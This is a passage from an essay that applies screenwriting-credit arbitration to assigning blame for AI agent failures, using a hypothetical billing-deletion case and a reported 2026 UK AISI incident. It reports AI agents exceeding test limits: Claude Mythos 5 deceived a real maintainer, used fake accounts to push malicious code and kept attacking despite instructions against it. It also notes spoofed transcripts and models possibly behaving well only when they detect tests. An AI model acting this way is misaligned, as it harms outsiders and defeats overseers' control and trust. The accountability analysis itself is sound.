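The guild's limit of 21 business days would be a relief to a reviewer waiting to hear whether they will lose their job. The limit is better suited to questions about what employees did than to questions about why an AI model behaved as it did, which can take months of experiments to answer. A panel could decide the employees' cases first and leave the developer's case open.

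### The billing case before a panel

Suppose the billing company's contracts with its staff, its customers and the developer require disputes about fault to go to a three-person panel appointed by an independent office. The parties are the customer, the developer, the billing company and four of its employees: the engineer, the manager, the reviewer and the head of operations, who set the workload. The agent isn't a party, but its actions are evidence.

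The office first has to establish which records are genuine, as a guild committee does with disputed drafts. Agents' records are not always genuine. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident at OpenAI and found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The guild can ask for a "cutting continuity", a written record of the film as edited, if the final script may not match what the crew filmed. The office could likewise compare the agent's log with the database's record of what disappeared.

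The panel then reads the log, the permission settings, the command as the reviewer saw it, the whole day's queue, the emails about staffing and the developer's instructions. Each party adds a short statement. The guild strongly prefers statements written by the writers themselves over ones by lawyers or agents. The same preference would suit this case, because one party has a legal department and another is worried about next month's rent. The reviewer should still be able to ask a union or a colleague for help.

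Suppose the records show that:

- checking the command properly would have taken 20 minutes
- the reviewer had complained in writing about the queue
- the manager had granted the standing permission for a one-week trial and never withdrawn it
- the developer had warned that the agent sometimes deletes records it can't repair.

The panel might reach these findings:

| Party | Contribution | At fault? |
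|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Asked for the repair | No, the request was reasonable |
| Reviewer | Approved the command | No, there was too little time to check it |
| Manager | Left the permission in place | Yes, the warning made a deletion foreseeable |
| Head of operations | Sent one person 200 commands | Yes, the complaint showed that this wasn't working |
| Billing company | Had no system for ending old permissions or answering complaints | Yes |
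| Developer | Supplied an agent that sometimes deletes records | Undecided until the panel sees its test results |

The panel could call each fault minor or serious, but it shouldn't give percentages, because they depend too much on what the calculation includes. It also wouldn't award the $100,000, which the customer could claim under the contract or in court.

The panel's most useful power would be over discipline. The company would agree in advance not to punish anyone for a failure unless the panel had found them at fault, so in this case it couldn't dismiss the reviewer. Few companies would accept that limit willingly. Writers had to organise to take control of credits from the studios, and employees might have to bargain collectively for this protection.

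### People seek credit and avoid blame

Writers in an arbitration want the arbiters to see every page they wrote, but people facing blame may want the panel to see as little as possible. If three writers each claim half of a script, their claims add up to 150%, and the arbiters can use the drafts to reduce the claims. If the manager, the head of operations and the developer each accept 10% of the blame for a failure, the other 70% is unassigned, and the evidence needed to assign it may be in an email that nobody mentions.

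Hu and colleagues designed their test of foreseeability so that nobody can escape responsibility by keeping poor records or skipping safety checks. To discourage parties from hiding evidence, a panel could go further and presume that a missing record would have counted against the party that had a duty to keep it. Unlike the guild's presumption about earlier drafts, this one should be open to rebuttal, because records are sometimes lost by accident.

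This rule wouldn't help the panel get evidence that nobody had a duty to keep, such as an email. To get such evidence, the panel would need to treat people who volunteer it more leniently than people who wait to be caught.

The guild's rule that writers can't read each other's statements would also become dangerous. It is tolerable when each writer is mainly praising their own work, but in a blame case they would be accusing each other, so everyone must be able to read the accusations and reply.

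Writers can also settle the credits privately if they all agree. If blame could be settled this way, the company in the billing case might offer the reviewer a good reference in return for accepting all of it. Everyone would then have agreed, but nobody would have a reason to fix the queue. The panel should therefore check any settlement against the evidence before accepting it.

### The injured customer is outside the guild

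The guild's members vote on its credit rules, and the arbiters and most of the writers they judge belong to it. The billing customer had no vote on how the company used its agent, but lost $100,000. A panel run by and for the AI industry might readily decide the deletion was bad luck.

So the customer should be a full party who can see the evidence, question the others' statements and get the panel's reasons. Customers should also help write the rules and choose some of the panel's members. Although screenwriters give up their right to sue over credit decisions, customers must keep theirs, because an unfair panel would otherwise leave them with no remedy.

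An agent can also harm people who have no contract with anyone involved and may not know that an agent was responsible. The guild lets a suitable representative take part for an unavailable writer. The office could similarly appoint someone to speak for these people.

### A threshold can excuse everyone

If four people contributed equally to a harm, each would have 25% of the blame, so a panel that used the guild's 33% threshold would name nobody. In the simplest Shapley calculation for the billing case, only the agent would pass the threshold, and it can't be held accountable.

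The guild keeps credits scarce partly to keep them valuable, but that reason doesn't apply to blame. A threshold would also let a company protect its managers from blame by having four of them sign every risky decision.

Having no minimum would be better. Under Hu and colleagues' "non-evasion" condition, everyone who made a real contribution to a harm they could have foreseen keeps some responsibility for it. Four people with equal shares would all appear in the findings. But the panel would need a better test for a real contribution than Hu and colleagues' own measure, which gives the manager and the reviewer zero.

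Without a threshold, the list of names could become as uninformative as a byline with 5,154 authors. Separating contribution from fault, as the table of findings does, prevents this. The table includes the engineer but shows that the panel did not blame them.

### Small acts can do great harm

Guild arbiters consider how much of the finished script each writer contributed. The amount of work someone did is a poor guide to blame, because leaving an old permission in place takes no work, while the engineer may have spent all morning describing the billing fault.

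The size of the loss isn't a good measure of blame either. Suppose two reviewers approve commands without reading them, and only one of the commands deletes anything, at a cost of $100,000. The reviewers were equally careless, but the one who approved that command is much more likely to lose their job.

The panel could avoid both mistakes by asking whether each person had the information, time, skill and authority to prevent the harm, and how they used them. It could also grade people's conduct before learning how much the customer had lost. The guild has a similar rule, which forbids writers to tell arbiters about money that depends on the credit. The panel would still need to know what losses people could have foreseen, because a dangerous command deserves more care than a harmless one.

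### Famous companies are hard to disguise

Calling a company "Deployer A" won't hide much if its 13-hour outage was in the newspapers. Experts might also recognise an AI model from its logs. Hiding names would work better for individual employees, whom outsiders usually don't know.

If a panel can't avoid knowing which company it is judging, it should at least have nothing to gain or lose from that company. Its members should declare any shares, jobs or research funding that connect them to the AI industry, and the parties should be able to challenge any member. A levy on every company that uses the panel should fund it, so that no company can reward a favourable decision.

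It is harder to decide whether the arbiters themselves should be anonymous. AI experts who work for a few large developers could face pressure from them, as the guild's arbiters do from producers. But a customer would have good reason to distrust a secret panel that had cleared a famous company. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the arbiters' names and interests with the decision, and to appoint them for fixed terms so that an angry company can't have them removed.

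### Leaving out the AI would blame the nearest person

The guild protects writers' pay and credit by treating whoever rewrites an AI-generated screenplay as its first writer. A panel that applied the same rule to blame would ignore the agent's decision to delete the records and treat the reviewer as the command's author, because the reviewer was the first person to handle it.

In the Shapley calculation, leaving out the agent tripled the reviewer's share of the blame. If the panel also overlooked the standing permission, the reviewer would bear all of it. A rule that protects writers would create a moral crumple zone every time it was applied to blame, so it would be the most harmful part of the credit procedure to copy.

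The panel should instead record the agent's choice as a cause and then ask who could have changed it. The developer could have trained the agent to ask before deleting anything, and the manager could have withdrawn its permission. The panel should fault these people only for what they did or failed to do. It should never give the reviewer the agent's share of the blame just because the reviewer saw the command last. If no one was at fault, the panel should say so and leave the customer's loss to the contract, insurance or the courts.

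### Two investigators, both involved

In July 2026, an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, raised many of these problems at once. The institute was testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in ten of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

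Anthropic was the developer. The institute was the deployer and the user, and was responsible for supervising the agents. The maintainer, like the billing customer, was an outsider who had not agreed to any of it.

The institute acknowledged its own part. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off safety filters, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It also admitted being too slow to reconsider whether these risks were still acceptable as models became more capable.

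Some of the institute's instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with such instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both sides seem to have contributed, since the institute ruled out the right answer and the model then broke the rule. But faulty instructions can't explain every violation, because agents also exceeded their limits in some runs with correct instructions.

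The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would harm a real person. It still continued in three of 25 runs that also included an explicit note not to attack.

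This is good evidence that the model had a problem of its own and wasn't simply confused by the institute's set-up. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded reasoning that helped it finish tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They couldn't confirm this because they lacked information about the training.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the deception "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time.

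According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped newer Claude models do better in similar tests, while the institute can't rule out that they behaved well because they realised they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs in the institute's broader simulated test, and the newer Claude models considered it much more often.

### What a neutral panel would have added

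Anthropic and the institute shared their findings and agreed on who could read the unredacted transcripts. They cooperated far better than OpenAI and Buckmaster did over Navier–Stokes, but each was investigating an incident it had helped cause.

A panel with the right to see Anthropic's training records could have tested the institute's main hypothesis. The guild has a similar power, because a studio must hand over all available drafts even if they undermine the credits it proposed.

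The panel could also have compared the two organisations' conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues deliberately covered only the model's behaviour, and the institute dealt with its own security separately. The panel would have had to judge whether it was reasonable in July 2026 to give such a capable model open internet access without live monitoring. The institute says such settings were common among evaluators. Expert peers would understand the reasons for them, but might be reluctant to condemn something they had done themselves.

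Anyone using the procedure would have to answer a similar question about training. In the institute's broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, six of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. If both companies' models do this, part of the fault may lie in methods the whole industry uses. That is a reason to spread the blame more widely, but it doesn't excuse either company.

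Third, a neutral panel could have checked the tools by having people, or another company's model, recheck a sample of the results. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the models they were testing, to run the simulations and classify the results. In a separate assessment of four other incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. Using a model was sensible because no team of people could read that many, and nothing suggests that the results were biased.

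The panel would also need a rule about the agent's own explanations. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by stating, on very weak grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. A panel should treat an agent's stated reasons as the guild treats a writer's statement, as possible leads rather than proof of what the agent knew or why it acted.

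Finally, the panel could have heard from the maintainer, who had to deal with the attack and might reasonably want an apology or payment for lost time. The institute says it worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users the model had contacted. That is an important courtesy, but it gave the maintainer no say in the outcome.

No panel could have worked out by argument alone why the newer models behave better, because that requires tests that the models can't recognise as tests. A panel would also have missed the guild's deadline, because the October analyses came out 87 days after the institute discovered the incident.

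The institute is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which could provide some of what a panel would. In the OpenAI case, METR worked on site for six days without payment, according to noze. Working unpaid kept METR financially independent, but as a private organisation it can't force a company to hand over its records.

### Finding causes before assigning blame

After its incident, the institute probably needed to find the causes, as an independent accident investigator does, more urgently than it needed a verdict. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs its tests. It could resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). That was three weeks before the institute and Anthropic published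 their explanations of the model's behaviour, so the institute didn't need to settle the blame before making the tests safer.

But refusing to assign blame doesn't stop others from assigning it, as Vasquez's case showed. If the billing company held only a blameless review, it could still dismiss the reviewer the following week. A blame panel would be useful mainly for limiting decisions like that.

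The company could therefore hold the blameless review first and go to a panel only if it wanted to punish someone or if the parties disputed who was at fault. The reviewers could give the panel the logs, settings and test results, but not what people had told them in confidence. Employees could then speak honestly without the company using their answers against them.

As a result, the panel would sometimes clear a person who had privately admitted a mistake. That seems acceptable when the workload made careful checking impossible. It would be much harder to accept if the reviewer had approved the deletion on purpose, so the promise of confidentiality should not cover deliberate harm.
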